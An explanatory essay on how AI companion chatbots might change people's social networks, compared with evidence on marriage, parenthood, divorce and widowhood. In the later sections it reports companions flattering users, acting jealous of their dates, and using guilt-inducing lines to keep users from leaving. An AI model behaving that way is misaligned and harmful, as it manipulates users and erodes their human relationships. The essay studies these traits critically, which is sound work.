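# Could AI companions reshape lifelong social networks as marriage and family do?

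## How social networks change with age, and where AI companions come in

A person's social network consists of the people they have relationships with, including relatives, friends, colleagues and neighbours. Its size and membership change over a lifetime, partly with age and partly through events such as marriage or the birth of a child. A spouse takes up time that once went to other people but also brings in-laws and new friends, so a single relationship can shape the rest of a network for decades. Millions of people now use chatbots as AI companions for friendship, romance or emotional support. These chatbots are available at any hour and can fill some of a partner's role in daily life. It is an open question whether they could also change a person's ties to other people, and whether those changes would last as long as the ones a partner brings.

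*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a national poll from May 2026 in which 69% of US adults thought AI would weaken bonds between people, 33% of them "a lot". By contrast, in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), 15% of chatbot users said the technology hurt their relationships with other people, 13% said it helped, and 72% said it did neither. The two results are hard to compare because the first poll asked about society and the future, while most respondents in the second use chatbots for searching or for work. People are also bad at noticing when a friendship lapses slowly, so better evidence comes from counting who is in their networks and counting again later.

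### How researchers count a network

The global network, the broadest measure, includes everyone with whom a person has a continuing relationship, including colleagues and neighbours. The much smaller personal network consists of the people someone is close to or turns to for support, usually a handful to a few dozen. Researchers also count friends and relatives separately, as the friendship network and the family network, which overlap with the other two. A cousin whom someone meets only at weddings belongs to the family and global networks but probably not to the personal one.

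Researchers get these numbers by asking people to list names in response to a prompt, known as a name generator. Some prompts are about feeling ("Who is close to you?"). Others are about help, such as whom the respondent would ask for a loan or talk to about a personal problem, and others go through roles such as siblings, children and workmates. The choice of prompt affects which people respondents list. A neighbour who minds the children every week may never be listed as "close", while an estranged brother will appear only on a list of siblings.

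Interviews also elicit more names than questionnaires, probably because an interviewer can ask "Anyone else?" when a person filling in a form would stop. *Social network changes and life events across the life span* (Wrzus et al., 2013), the largest review of this research, found that the method of assessment affected the reported size of global, personal and family networks. A count of twelve close people therefore means little unless we know what question produced it, and researchers who changed their method halfway through a study could easily mistake the effect for a gain or loss of friends.

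### The pattern across adulthood

Wrzus and colleagues conducted a meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 277 studies with 177,635 participants, from adolescents to the very old. The global network grew until young adulthood and then shrank steadily. Personal and friendship networks shrank throughout adulthood. The family network stayed about the same size from adolescence to old age, although its members can change completely as parents die and children are born. Colleagues and neighbours were important only at particular ages.

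If a researcher compares 30-year-olds with 70-year-olds in a single year, the older group may have fewer friends because they have aged or because their generation never had as many. Studies that follow the same people over time avoid this problem, and Wrzus and colleagues found the same age pattern in both kinds of study. They also found that personal and friendship networks had shrunk over the previous 35 years, a decline that began long before modern chatbots. A fall in the number of friends during the 2020s would therefore not by itself be evidence of displacement, meaning that time or closeness given to an AI companion has reduced time or closeness with other people.

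Two theories offer explanations of the age pattern, and the meta-analysis took its predictions from both. The psychologists Robert Kahn and Toni Antonucci proposed convoy theory in 1980. In this theory, each person goes through life with a group of others, like vehicles travelling together for protection. Researchers often draw the group as three circles around the individual. The innermost circle holds the people without whom life is hard to imagine, and it tends to stay stable. People in the outer circles are there largely because of a role, such as workmate or parent of a child's classmate, and they tend to drop away when the role ends. This fits both the steady family network and the colleagues and neighbours who come and go with particular stages of life.

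Socioemotional selectivity theory, developed by the psychologist Laura Carstensen, holds that people choose their company partly according to how much time they think they have left. Someone who expects to live for decades has reason to put up with dull or awkward company, because a new acquaintance may prove useful or interesting, or become a friend. Someone who expects little more time has less reason to wait for such benefits and keeps to people whose company is rewarding now. On this account, older people's smaller networks reflect choice as well as loss. In a 1990 study by Carstensen and Barbara Fredrickson, older people were more likely than younger ones to prefer familiar company, but younger people showed the same preference when they imagined that they were about to move across the country. Any approaching ending, not just the end of life, seems to be enough to produce this preference.

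The theory explains the timing less well. Friendship networks shrink throughout adulthood, but few 32-year-olds think their time is running out. The many smaller endings in adult life, such as leaving a city or a job, might have a similar effect. A simpler explanation for the early part of the decline is that work, partners and children take up people's time. Wrzus and colleagues concluded that life events typical of certain ages explain part of the change with age. The two theories are compatible, since one is mainly about which ties last and the other is about why people let the rest go.

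### Loneliness, isolation and the size of an effect

Loneliness is the feeling of having less or poorer company than one wants, and researchers measure it by asking people how often they feel left out or lack companionship. Isolation means having few contacts, and is measured by counting them. Someone who sees two friends a month may be quite content, and a widower may be very lonely despite having four attentive children.

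AI companions could ease loneliness without adding anyone to a person's social network, or even while that network shrinks. Someone whose friends have drifted away may not miss them if a chatbot is always available to talk. Studies would need to measure both loneliness and the number of friends to detect this.

Researchers use different loneliness scales, with different ranges, so they convert their results into standardised effects. The unit is the standard deviation, which describes how widely scores typically spread around the average. Suppose that scores on a loneliness scale have a standard deviation of 10 points, and that companion users average 42 where non-users average 40. The standardised difference, written d, is

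d = (42 − 40) / 10 = 0.2

By a common rule of thumb, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that the two groups overlap almost entirely, with about 58% of users lonelier than the average non-user, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

When the predictor varies by degree, as hours of use do, researchers report β instead. It is the number of standard deviations by which the outcome differs when the predictor is one standard deviation higher, usually after adjusting for other things such as age. On the same scale, a β of 0.1 would mean that a person whose use is one standard deviation above average scores about one point higher on loneliness. Neither d nor β shows what caused the difference, since the lonelier users in the example might have been lonelier before they opened the app.

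### What counts as an AI companion

Many people find company in products that nobody designed for it, so a definition based on the designer's purpose would exclude those products. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) instead define an AI companion as any AI system that provides companionship for a human, whatever its makers intended and whatever else the person uses it for. The care and support need only appear mutual to the human, and the definition leaves open whether the system feels anything. It also includes robots, virtual pets and video game characters. Because most research on adults concerns chatbots, "AI companion" refers below only to chatbots that provide companionship.

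Dedicated companion apps such as Replika, Character.ai and Nomi run on large language models, the same kind of text-generating system that runs ChatGPT. Their developers add human-like avatars, personalities that the user can customise, and long-term memory, according to the British research organisation Autonomy (2025). Memory probably does the most to make a series of chats resemble a relationship. The app stores details from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model later, so the character can ask how a job interview went. The American Institute for Boys and Men (2025), a research group, describes the core design goal of such apps as attachment rather than efficiency.

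General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude have a different purpose. Their makers sell them for work, study and everyday questions. According to Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps*, these companies describe companion-like use as rare. Still, users can easily turn an assistant into something closer to a companion. In May 2026 the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University in North Carolina polled people who use AI for social, emotional or personal purposes. Its report, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), found that 19% had named their chatbot and 16% had customised its personality. In the six months before the poll, 83% had used ChatGPT and only 8% Character.ai. These figures do not prove that they confided in ChatGPT, but general assistants reach so many more people that a small share of their users can outnumber a dedicated app's whole audience.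 Among all US adults, Gottfried and colleagues found 44% using ChatGPT and 3% using Character.ai.

The counting methods above are also poorly suited to AI companions. Knox and colleagues expect social networks to include AI members as well as human ones if AI companionship becomes common, but respondents to name generators are asked to list only people. In the Elon poll, 39% of users had told AI things they would not tell anyone else, and 53% turned to it for advice on difficult situations with other people, a kind of help that many name generators cover. If a respondent used to discuss family quarrels with a sister and now discusses them with ChatGPT, a standard questionnaire would show one fewer name and no sign of the AI.

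### How many adults use one, and how many are attached

Estimates for 2026 run from 4% to nearly 80%, depending on the question and on whom the pollsters asked. The low figure is from the Pew Research Center survey by Gottfried and colleagues, who questioned 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half (49%) used chatbots at all. Four per cent of all adults used them for companionship, which is roughly ten million people, and 10% used them for emotional support or advice. The age breakdown in Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) is steep for support, from 20% of those aged 18 to 29 down to 2% of those aged 65 and over. For companionship it runs from 7% to 1%. (Teenagers report far more use, with 52% in a 2025 US estimate turning to AI companions at least a few times a month.)

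The Elon poll produced a much higher figure, classing 27% of adult internet users as AI companion users. The pollsters counted anyone who used a language model and had, in the past six months, used AI for at least one of seven purposes. These included romantic chat and company when lonely, but amusement was by far the most common. Someone who had only asked ChatGPT for a limerick could therefore qualify. The answers from the 1,000 people who qualified are more useful than the 27% figure, especially when converted into shares of all adult internet users.

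| Answer in the Imagining the Digital Future Center poll | Share of those screened in | Approximate share of all adult internet users |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to entertain themselves | 66% | 18% |
| Used AI for advice on personal matters | 38% | 10% |
| Used AI when feeling lonely | 20% | 5% |
| Used AI for romantic chat | 9% | 2% |
| Feel emotionally connected to at least one AI tool | 36% | 10% |
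| Consider their AI a friend | 31% | 8% |
| Would miss talking to it about personal matters "a lot" | 24% | 6% |
| Would rather talk with AI than with friends or family | 11% | 3% |

Compared this way, the two surveys mostly agree. About 5% of internet users turn to AI when lonely, and 10% seek personal advice from it. Pew's figures are 4% for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Both surveys may slightly undercount users of dedicated companion apps, because their opening questions gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot as examples of chatbots, and someone who uses only Replika might have answered no.

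Far more people have tried an AI companion than feel attached to one. In a US and British survey by the independent researcher Walter Pasquarelli, which Axios reported, nearly 80% of 18- to 34-year-olds had "some experience" of chatbots for companionship. Fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34 felt an emotional bond with an AI system, and no other age group had a higher rate. According to the American Institute for Boys and Men, around a third of men aged 18 to 30 have used a romantic AI companion, but only somewhat more than a third of those users spend over an hour a week with it.

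Some people presumably also become attached to AI through ordinary use rather than by seeking company, since more people in the Elon poll felt emotionally connected to an AI tool than had used one when lonely. The strength of these bonds is hard to judge. Of those screened in, 31% called their AI a friend, but 36% would not miss talking to it about personal matters at all, and 59% would rather have a conversation with friends or family. The relationships are also short by the standards of a marriage, with only 17% having lasted three years or more.

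## What marriage, parenthood, divorce and widowhood do to other relationships

In sociology, the withdrawal hypothesis holds that people see less of friends and relatives as they become more involved with a romantic partner, so their network shrinks when they start dating and again when they move in together and marry. But partners also bring in new people, so the network could grow or shrink overall. Researchers have reached different answers partly because some compared couples with single people at a single point in time, while others followed the same people into and out of relationships.

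### How a partner can narrow or widen a network

The simplest reason to expect a loss is that time is limited. *Stability in social networks* expresses the limit as an equation. Take a person X with five close ties, a₁ to a₅, and let T(X, aᵢ) be the share of X's time that goes to each of them. Then

T(X, a₁) + T(X, a₂) + T(X, a₃) + T(X, a₄) + T(X, a₅) = 1

At first, X might give each of the five friends a fifth of their time. If a partner then takes half of X's time, each friend gets a tenth, half of what they had before. In this model, a friendship is stronger the more time two people spend together, so all five friendships weaken. X may prefer to let one or two go and keep the rest as they were.

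The equation overstates the trade-off between time with a partner and time with friends. A couple can make time for each other by watching less television or working less overtime instead of seeing friends less, and an evening with a partner and two friends counts towards three relationships at once. But new couples often want to be alone together, so the trade-off is probably real at that stage.

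A partner can also reduce the need for other company. According to a research brief from the University of Texas, married men and women tend to name their spouse as their closest confidant, and men are less likely than women to have a close relationship with anyone else. Someone who has already talked through a bad day at home has less reason to ring a friend about it, even on a free evening. If lack of time is what keeps friends away, they should return once the intense early phase is over, but if the spouse has taken over their role, they should stay distant until the marriage ends, then come closer.

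Marriage adds in-laws and the partner's friends, and parenthood later adds people met through children. In-laws may add fewer close relationships than one would expect. In *Family and Friends*, the sociologists Jesper Rözer, Gerald Mollenhorst and Anne-Rigt Poortman tested whether relatives bring in other relatives. People with a partner, children or siblings did have more family members in their personal network, but mainly because they named those same relatives. Having one kind of relative had little to do with whether people named other kinds. A spouse's parents and cousins probably enlarge the family network much more than the personal one.

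### What the pooled studies found

The meta-analysis by Wrzus and colleagues also estimated how networks change with particular life events, but it had surprisingly little data on marriage. Three studies measured friendship networks and together gave a d of +0.38, meaning more friends after marriage. The confidence interval, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well, includes zero, so these studies are also compatible with no change. A single study measured the personal network and found it smaller after marriage, with a d of −0.32.

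Kalmijn (2024), in *Comparing Neighbors and Friends in Age-Related Network Changes*, analysed a Swiss survey of people aged 55 to 90 in which the number of close friends had a standard deviation of about 4. On that scale, a d of +0.38 would be one and a half extra friends, and a d of −0.32 would be between one and one and a half fewer close people. Both results could be true, since a personal network includes relatives and someone might gain friends while growing less close to a brother. But chance is as good an explanation, because only a few of the 277 studies in the meta-analysis address how marriage affects a network.

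Other events were all followed by smaller networks. Personal networks were smaller after the birth of a child (d = −0.44), and family networks were smaller after a divorce (d = −0.43), presumably because former in-laws dropped out. The estimate for the loss of a spouse was −0.35. By the usual rule of thumb, these are small to medium effects. Part of the decrease after widowhood may simply be the loss of the spouse, if the widowed person had named them as part of the network.

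Wrzus and colleagues also found that changes were larger in the first two years after an event than later. That would fit a disruption from which people recover, and it means that a study's results depend on when researchers follow up. A network may be at its smallest after 12 months and show little sign of the event after six years.

### Does falling in love cost two friends?

The best-known claim in this field is that people who start a romantic relationship typically lose two close friends. It comes from an online survey of 540 people, with an average age of 28, by the Oxford researchers Max Burton-Chellew and Robin Dunbar. They asked about the inner circle, the few people whom someone sees at least once a week and can turn to for support. Dunbar presented the results at the British Science Festival in 2010, and the claim has circulated since Connor (2010) reported it in *The price of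 love*.

Single people in the survey had about five people in their inner circle, and people in a relationship had about four. Whether that is a loss of one or two depends on where the partner goes:

Whole circle: 5 − 4 = 1 fewer

Everyone except the partner: 5 − (4 − 1) = 2 fewer

The famous two is the second figure (strictly, slightly under two), which already allows for the partner's arrival. The first figure is the better guide to how many people a person can call on in a crisis. According to Kelty, in *Falling in love costs you friends*, single people had one extra relative and one extra friend, so a more accurate headline would have been that people with a partner have one fewer close friend and one fewer close relative, which is still a lot out of five.

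The larger problem is that the word "costs" implies a loss of friends that the study did not observe. Connor called the study an experiment, but Burton-Chellew and Dunbar surveyed each person once and compared those who had a partner with those who did not. The people with partners may have had smaller circles before the relationship began, or they may have wanted a partner because they had few people to rely on. *Stability in social networks* nevertheless repeats the figure as a loss that happens when someone begins a new relationship.

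The survey's results by age make the simple story less certain. The difference was mainly among people under 36. As Kelty reports it, people in relationships had about the same number of close ties at every age, while single people had many when young and fewer as they got older. Burton-Chellew suggested that single people suffer as their friends find partners and start families. If so, some of the loss of close ties falls on the couple's friends and would not appear in the couple's own answers. People still single at 45 may also have been less sociable to begin with than most people who are single at 22.

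Roughly 9% of respondents, about 50 people, said they had an additional romantic partner they could call on for help. Their networks were no smaller than those of people with one partner, although a second partner should crowd out more friends if partners do so by taking up time. Fifty people are too few to rule out a modest difference, but the result doesn't support the idea that all time spent with a partner is taken from friends.

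### Following people into a relationship

Researchers can get closer to cause and effect by comparing each person with their own earlier answers, a method called fixed-effects regression. Suppose Anna named eight friends when she was single and six three years later, when she had a boyfriend. If she was equally shy both times, her shyness cannot explain the change. The method removes the effects of every stable difference between people, including those nobody measured. It does not remove the effects of other things that changed in the meantime. Anna may have moved to another city for her boyfriend's job, and the move could explain why she named fewer friends.

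*Romantic relationship formation, maintenance and changes in personal networks* (2015), by Rözer and colleagues, is the largest test of the withdrawal hypothesis with this method. It used interviews from 2008 and 2011 with 6,640 Germans aged 16 to 39. Contacts outside the family decreased after people started a relationship, as the hypothesis predicts, but increased again after two years of dating and also after two years of living together. The researchers concluded that people adjust their networks to each phase of a relationship and that there is no reason to fear lasting isolation.

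This pattern fits the explanation based on time better than the one based on need, since friends returned although the partner was still there. It also helps explain how Burton-Chellew and Dunbar could find a gap, because a survey of people in their twenties will include many new couples, who are at the stage when they see their friends least. The German result also has a weakness, because the researchers interviewed people only twice, three years apart, and could not follow any one couple through the whole sequence of withdrawal and return. They had to piece it together from people at different stages, from those with new partners to those who had been together for years.

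A network can stay the same size while its members change, so some researchers measure turnover, or "churn", as well. Klärner, Keim and von der Lippe (2016), in *Social network dynamics in the course of family formation*, calculate it as

churn = (new ties + lost ties) / (new ties + kept ties + lost ties)

A churn of 0 means every name is the same as before, and 1 means every name is different. If someone lists ten people, and five years later lists six of them plus four new ones, churn is (4 + 4) / (4 + 6 + 4) = 0.57, even though the list is still ten names long.

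For *Life course transitions and changes in network ties* (2022), the sociologists Jordan Weiss, Leora Lawton and Claude Fischer surveyed younger and older US adults three times. Young adults had more turnover in their networks after they married, moved in with a partner or had a child, but none of these events changed the share of relatives in their networks. Among people between middle and old age, no family or work event was associated with any of the network changes the researchers measured. They took this to mean that older people's relationships are stable enough to survive such events. That would fit convoy theory, in which the inner circle lasts, but events such as remarriage are also rarer at that age, and a study can easily miss the effect of an event that only a few participants experienced.

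### Fewer new friends

The German and US studies don't show whether people whose networks shrink drop friends, or keep the ones they have and stop making new ones. In *Romance matters* (2024), Haoyang Zhang and Diane Felmlee used a statistical model that estimates separately the chances of a friendship starting and ending. Their data came from 133 pupils in Glasgow who, in the mid-1990s, named up to six friends and said whether they were dating. Those with a boyfriend or girlfriend were no more likely than the others to lose a friend over the following year. But they were significantly less likely to make a new one, and when they did, it tended to be someone who was also dating.

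Zhang told Dolan (2024), in *New psychology research sheds light on the link between romance and friendships*, that this was unexpected, because earlier work on limited time and emotional capacity had suggested a conflict with existing friends. The effect could easily go unnoticed in ordinary life, because no friend has been abandoned and nobody complains.

Over many years, however, a shortage of new friends can shrink a network as much as quarrels do, because some friendships always lapse. Suppose that a woman has ten friends, loses touch with 10% of them each year and makes one new friend a year. Her total stays at ten. If a relationship halves the number of new friends she makes, the total follows the rule

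next year's friends = 0.9 × this year's friends + 0.5

She has nine friends after two years, eight after five, and fewer than seven after ten, and the number eventually settles at five. These numbers are invented, but they show how a study lasting a year or two could find almost no loss even if the final loss was large.

The Glasgow results are weak evidence that this happens to adults. The sample was small, the pupils could name no more than six friends, and teenage relationships seldom last long enough for such a process to go far. The German study is evidence against a permanent slowdown, because contacts outside the family recovered while the relationships continued. Married couples may also make new friends together in ways that 15-year-old couples do not.

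### Parenthood replaces some friends with neighbours

Studies of parenthood agree more than studies of marriage do. *Longitudinal analyses of the effects of age, marriage, and parenthood* (Kalmijn, 2012) tracked changes within the same people over 12 years. After becoming parents, people had less contact with friends and acquaintances but more with neighbours, and the increase made up for the decrease. *The timing of parenthood and its effect on social contact and support* (Rözer, Poortman and Mollenhorst) found the same shift from friends to neighbours in Swiss Household Panel data from 1999 to 2010. The shift differed between men and women, and between people who had children early and those who had them late.

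A baby makes it hard to cross town for dinner but easy to meet other parents nearby. Parents' preferences may also affect whom they see. Klärner and colleagues describe research from the 1980s in which new parents had more contact with relatives and other parents of young children, but saw fewer people frequently. Overall network size fell only among unemployed mothers with little education, who perhaps had fewer chances to replace the people they lost.

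In their own study, they interviewed 98 young adults and members of their networks in the German cities of Rostock and Lübeck between 2004 and 2006. In 2011 they interviewed 18 of them again, 11 of whom had since become parents or had another child. Each person placed names on a chart of concentric circles according to how important the people were to them. The average network had 18 members both times, but its composition had changed as people found others who suited their new stage of life. Both their own parenthood and their friends' mattered, so a person could lose a friend when either of them had a child.

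The stable average of 18 is weak evidence because the researchers reached only 29 of the original 98 people. Many of the 98 had moved or changed their email address. People who had moved are the most likely to have lost friends, so the study probably missed some of the largest changes.

The type of network probably explains part of the difference between this and the fall of 0.44 standard deviations in the meta-analysis. Wrzus and colleagues' figure is for the personal network, and a neighbour with a toddler of the same age may be welcome company long before she is a confidante. New parents can therefore have many people around them and still have fewer to rely on. The US study is consistent with this, since the birth of a child was the only event after which young adults became less confident that the people in their network would support them.

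### Divorce, widowhood and "greedy" marriage

The American sociologists Naomi Gerstel and Natalia Sarkisian argued in 2006 that marriage is a "greedy" institution, the sociologist Lewis Coser's term for organisations that demand exclusive loyalty. In US survey data, they found that married people had less contact with their parents, siblings, friends and neighbours, and gave them less help, than people who had never married. Their argument challenged the popular view that marriage ties people to a community. But like Burton-Chellew and Dunbar, they compared married people with other people, who might have differed from them anyway. If marriage itself keeps people away from their friends, they should see those friends more when it ends.

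Kalmijn made both kinds of comparison using answers from 5,585 people in the Swiss Household Panel between 1999 and 2019. Participants reported how many close friends they had and how many times a month they were in contact with them, by telephone or in person. The table shows first how people's answers changed after their own marriage ended, and then how people of other marital statuses differed from married people.

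| Comparison in Kalmijn's study | Number of friends | Contacts with friends per month |
|---|---|---|
| Same people, after divorce or separation | −0.02 | +0.79 |
| Same people, after widowhood | +0.04 | +1.45 |
| Divorced people compared with married people | −0.13 | +1.86 |
| Widowed people compared with married people | −0.12 | +1.50 |
| Never-married people compared with married people | −0.10 | +1.89 |

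Married people in later life see and call their friends less than everyone else does, but there is no statistically significant difference in how many friends they have. The differences in contact are all statistically significant, and they are considerable given the sample average of 4.6 contacts a month. After a divorce or a spouse's death, people also felt they could expect more practical help and understanding from their friends, by a little over half a point on a scale from 0 to 10.

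Divorced people had 1.86 more contacts a month than married people, but those who divorced during the study gained only 0.79, so the immediate effect of divorce explains less than half of the gap. Divorced people may always have been keener on seeing friends, or contact may keep growing for many years after a separation. Widowed people had 1.50 more contacts a month than married people, and those widowed during the study gained almost as many, 1.45. A spouse's death depends far less on a person's character than a divorce does, so it makes sense that comparing widowed people with married people gives nearly the right answer, while the same comparison for divorced people is misleading.

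The earlier study by Kalmijn also found that contact and support rose after both events, more so after widowhood and especially for women. Together, the results favour the need-based explanation, at least for older couples. Their friends had been available all along and became more important when the spouse was gone. The rise after a death could also have other causes. Friends rally round the bereaved, and someone who spent two years nursing a sick husband may have had little chance to see anyone. Neither would mean that a healthy marriage had kept friends at a distance.

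The 2012 study found that friendships became less important when people married, but it found no effect on weaker ties such as acquaintances. The change was in how close people were to their friends, not in how many they had. The later study includes some people who first married after 55, but too few to give a clear result.

These findings seem to conflict with the meta-analysis, in which networks were smaller after a spouse's death and family networks were smaller after a divorce. Most of the conflict comes from differences in who is counted and whether the measure is the number of people or the amount of contact. A widow can lose her husband, keep the same four friends and phone them twice as often. A divorced man can lose touch with a dozen in-laws and see more of his old schoolfriends. Both would have fewer people in their networks but might well have more conversations.

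### Who finds a partner in the first place

All comparisons between couples and single people are affected by selection, because the two groups differed before any of them met a partner. *A developmental perspective on personality–relationship transactions* (Bühler, Mund and colleagues, 2022) used large national panels from Germany, Australia and Britain to test whether personality predicted events such as moving in together or separating, and whether personality changed afterwards. Both effects were uncommon, but the first, selection, was stronger. Earlier studies reviewed in the paper found that more extraverted and sociable people were more likely to enter a first relationship. None of the five broad personality traits predicted who would be widowed, which supports treating widowhood as the cleaner test.

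Researchers studying shyness followed 1,710 young Dutch adults from about age 19 to 29 and asked whether they were timid, secretive or preferred to be alone. Those who were more withdrawn were less likely ever to have had a relationship (β = −0.32) and were older when they first had one (β = 0.14). They also became moderately less withdrawn when they entered their first relationship (β = −0.33). However, having a partner at one interview did not predict being less withdrawn at the next, about three years later. A first relationship may lead a shy person to spend more time with other people rather than less, although the study measured their habits and not how many friends they had.

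This kind of selection should make couples look better connected, because sociable people tend to have more friends and find partners sooner. Burton-Chellew and Dunbar still found smaller networks among people with partners, so the true narrowing could be larger than their figure suggests. But people who prefer one deep relationship to a busy social life may be especially likely to settle down early, which would exaggerate the narrowing. A single survey can't show which bias is larger. Following the same people over time removes both, provided that their preference for one deep relationship doesn't change.

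### Which effects are well supported

The shift from friends towards neighbours after the birth of a child has the best support. Long panel studies that compare the same people before and after a birth show it, and it has an obvious practical cause. The rise in contact with friends after widowhood is nearly as well supported, because comparing widowed people with others gives very similar results to comparing the same people before and after they were widowed. However, the detailed figures come from one country and one age group. Contacts outside the family probably also fall at the start of a relationship. The evidence comes from a large German sample, and the recovery after two years fits Wrzus and colleagues' finding that changes are greatest early on.

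The claim that falling in love means losing two close friends is much weaker, because it presents a difference between groups as a loss and gets the number of friends wrong. Any claim about how marriage itself affects network size is also much weaker, because many couples now live together for years before they marry, and most of the change may happen before the wedding.

There is also little sign that losing a spouse usually transforms the rest of a person's social life. *Social network transitions among middle-aged Australians* sorted people aged 45 to 64 into five types of network, such as those centred on the household or on the neighbourhood and community, and sorted them again eight years later. About 86% were still in the same type. The only other common path, followed by 3%, was from a married network centred on the neighbourhood and community to an unmarried one of the same kind.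 Losing a spouse seldom moved people into a wholly different kind of network, though types this broad would hide the loss of a few friends.

The evidence is weakest on long-term effects. The German researchers followed couples for three years and the Glasgow researchers followed theirs for about one, but a marriage can last fifty. If having a partner mainly reduces how many new friends people make, most of the effect would come after these studies ended.

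## Three predictions about AI companions and human relationships

A spouse takes up time that would have gone to friends and meets needs that friends used to meet. An AI companion could do both, so some researchers expect companions to replace human relationships. Others expect them to add something, by filling hours when nobody else is around or by giving shy people practice in conversation. Companions may also change very little, if the people who take them up had few close ties to begin with. The effect may depend on product design as well as psychology, since a chatbot that sends reproachful messages whenever its user goes out may affect relationships very differently from one that asks afterwards how the party went.

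### Replacement: people come to seem like hard work

The simplest argument for replacement is that time spent on artificial relationships detracts from human ones. *Chatbots as social companions* (2023) traces this argument to the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, who made it in 2010. According to PsyPost, the psychologists Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn argue more specifically that because companions are always available and feel compelling in the moment, easy but shallow conversations with them may crowd out more rewarding ones with people.

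A chatbot could take time away from friendships without being as good as a friend. Jeffrey Hall of the University of Kansas, quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025), denies that AI can supplant friendship: "It may taste like friendship, but it lacks the fundamental ingredients." Even if Hall is right, a companion might keep someone at home on a Friday night, and that person would lose an evening with friends and get nothing comparable in return.

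*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who use AI companions come to judge human relationships by a different standard. A companion replies at once, at any hour, and the conversation is mostly about the user. Someone who gets used to this may start to find the compromises of human relationships effortful or unrewarding. This could explain why they would choose the chatbot over their friends, which competition for time does not explain. As they turn to the companion more often and to people less, they get even more used to easy conversation, so a small initial shift could grow.

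*The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults in relationships with AI companions, describes both processes. Some participants said they could focus almost entirely on their own needs, which might make the demands of a human partner feel like a burden. Others described competition for their attention, including one who said that talking to her companion had made her less interested in talking to her boyfriend. Her account fits the replacement view, but she may instead have turned to the chatbot because the relationship was already going stale.

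### Which features would do the damage

Knox and colleagues attribute the danger to particular traits of AI companions rather than to AI companionship itself. One is sycophancy, a tendency to flatter and agree with users even when this conflicts with the truth or with their long-term interests. Another is unconditional amiability, a tendency to always like the user and never express anger, contempt or disgust. A companion that isn't sycophantic can still be unconditionally amiable if it corrects a user's facts or refuses a harmful request but never takes offence, so making chatbots more truthful would solve only part of the problem. A user who is rude all evening would find the companion just as warm the next morning, and might come to expect the same of people.

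If a product also lets users reset the companion to an earlier state, they can undo a quarrel instead of learning to make up. Knox and colleagues think this could leave people without the repair skills that human relationships require.

Other traits affect the user's contacts more directly. One is what Knox and colleagues call "high attachment anxiety", meaning that the companion acts needy, jealous or manipulative when the user gives attention to someone else. One Replika user reported that the chatbot had said several times that it preferred the user not to date anyone else. Companions also tend to work poorly with groups. Knox and colleagues compare them to YouTube, which cannot recommend videos for several viewers at once and so gives people a reason to watch alone. A companion therefore competes with friends for the user's time more than a spouse does, because couples can see friends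 together.

Knox and colleagues present all these links as hypotheses for others to test, and they drew the traits from real incidents, expert discussion and science fiction. Their list identifies possible harms but gives little evidence of how often they occur. They also treat replacement as dependent on design. They count a companion as harmful if its user ends up worse off than without it, or worse off than with a more responsibly designed one. A jealous chatbot could be harmful in the second sense even if its user would have been just as isolated without it.

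De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, proposes that companions can also replace human relationships by appealing to the wish to look after someone. Companion apps often present the character as vulnerable or in need. An audit of five major platforms found that all of them used emotional manipulation when users tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" A user who stays is giving care as well as receiving it, and may have less left for a sister or an elderly neighbour. If replacement works this way, users who feel guiltier about logging off should withdraw more from other people than users who rely on their companion just as much for comfort but feel less guilt. Competition for time gives no reason to expect this difference, so a study could tell the two mechanisms apart.

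### What friends and relatives lose

Most research on AI companions is about their effects on the user. Zhang and colleagues argue that the people around the user lose something too, and describe the possible change as a move from "bowling alone" to "chatting alone". The political scientist Robert Putnam argued in his 2000 book *Bowling Alone* that taking part in social life sustains networks, reciprocity and trust. Phones and social media also take up time, but users spend much of it communicating with other people. When a user spends an hour with a chatbot instead of a friend, the friend loses that hour of company too.

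Suppose that 50 people in a town of 1,000 adults each give up two hours a week with someone who has no companion. The users lose

50 × 2 = 100 hours

and the people they used to see lose another 100 hours between them. A survey comparing users with non-users would find the first loss, at two hours each. Spread over the other 950 adults, the second comes to about six minutes each, which no questionnaire would detect. Yet it would fall on particular people, and for a widowed father whose daughter stops visiting, two hours might be half of his company for the week.

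The calculation assumes that the friends do not find other company, though many would, and that the hours would otherwise have been spent with people. Even so, the argument reveals a blind spot that surveys of couples share.

Knox and colleagues extend the argument about time to influence. People pick up habits and values from friends and friends of friends. If AI systems made up a large share of a network, people would take more of their norms from AI, including indirectly, through friends who have AI companions. That might slow changes in social values or make it easier for whoever controls the systems to manipulate many people at once. In the US, 4% of adults use chatbots for companionship, so this concern is mostly about a possible future.

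### Do users really give people up?

Users' own accounts give mixed support to the prediction that AI companions will replace human relationships. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026) argues that validation without conflict raises expectations to a level no human partner can sustain. But eight of its participants regarded AI relationships as a complement to real-life romance, though one of the eight also admitted using the AI as a substitute when friends were unsatisfying. Another participant thought having both kinds of partner was disrespectful and planned to end the AI relationship when they met someone in real life.

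The psychologist Paul Bloom makes a broader objection in *A.I. Is About to Solve Loneliness. That's a Problem* (2025). He notes that people surrounded by TikTok, pornography and Candy Crush still meet for drinks and go on dates. An hour with an AI companion may replace an hour of television rather than an hour with a friend. However, none of those distractions can remember a person's bad week and ask about it, as a companion can, so it is only modestly reassuring that friendships have survived them.

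### Addition: company when nobody else is there

AI companions could add to human relationships rather than displace them if people use them when no friend is available. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), by De Freitas and three colleagues, starts from the idea that people may do this. Bloom once opened ChatGPT after three in the morning with insomnia, when the alternative was to lie awake or wake somebody up, and found the conversation unexpectedly calming. Bloom also points out that there is not enough money or staff to give every lonely person a sympathetic listener day after day.

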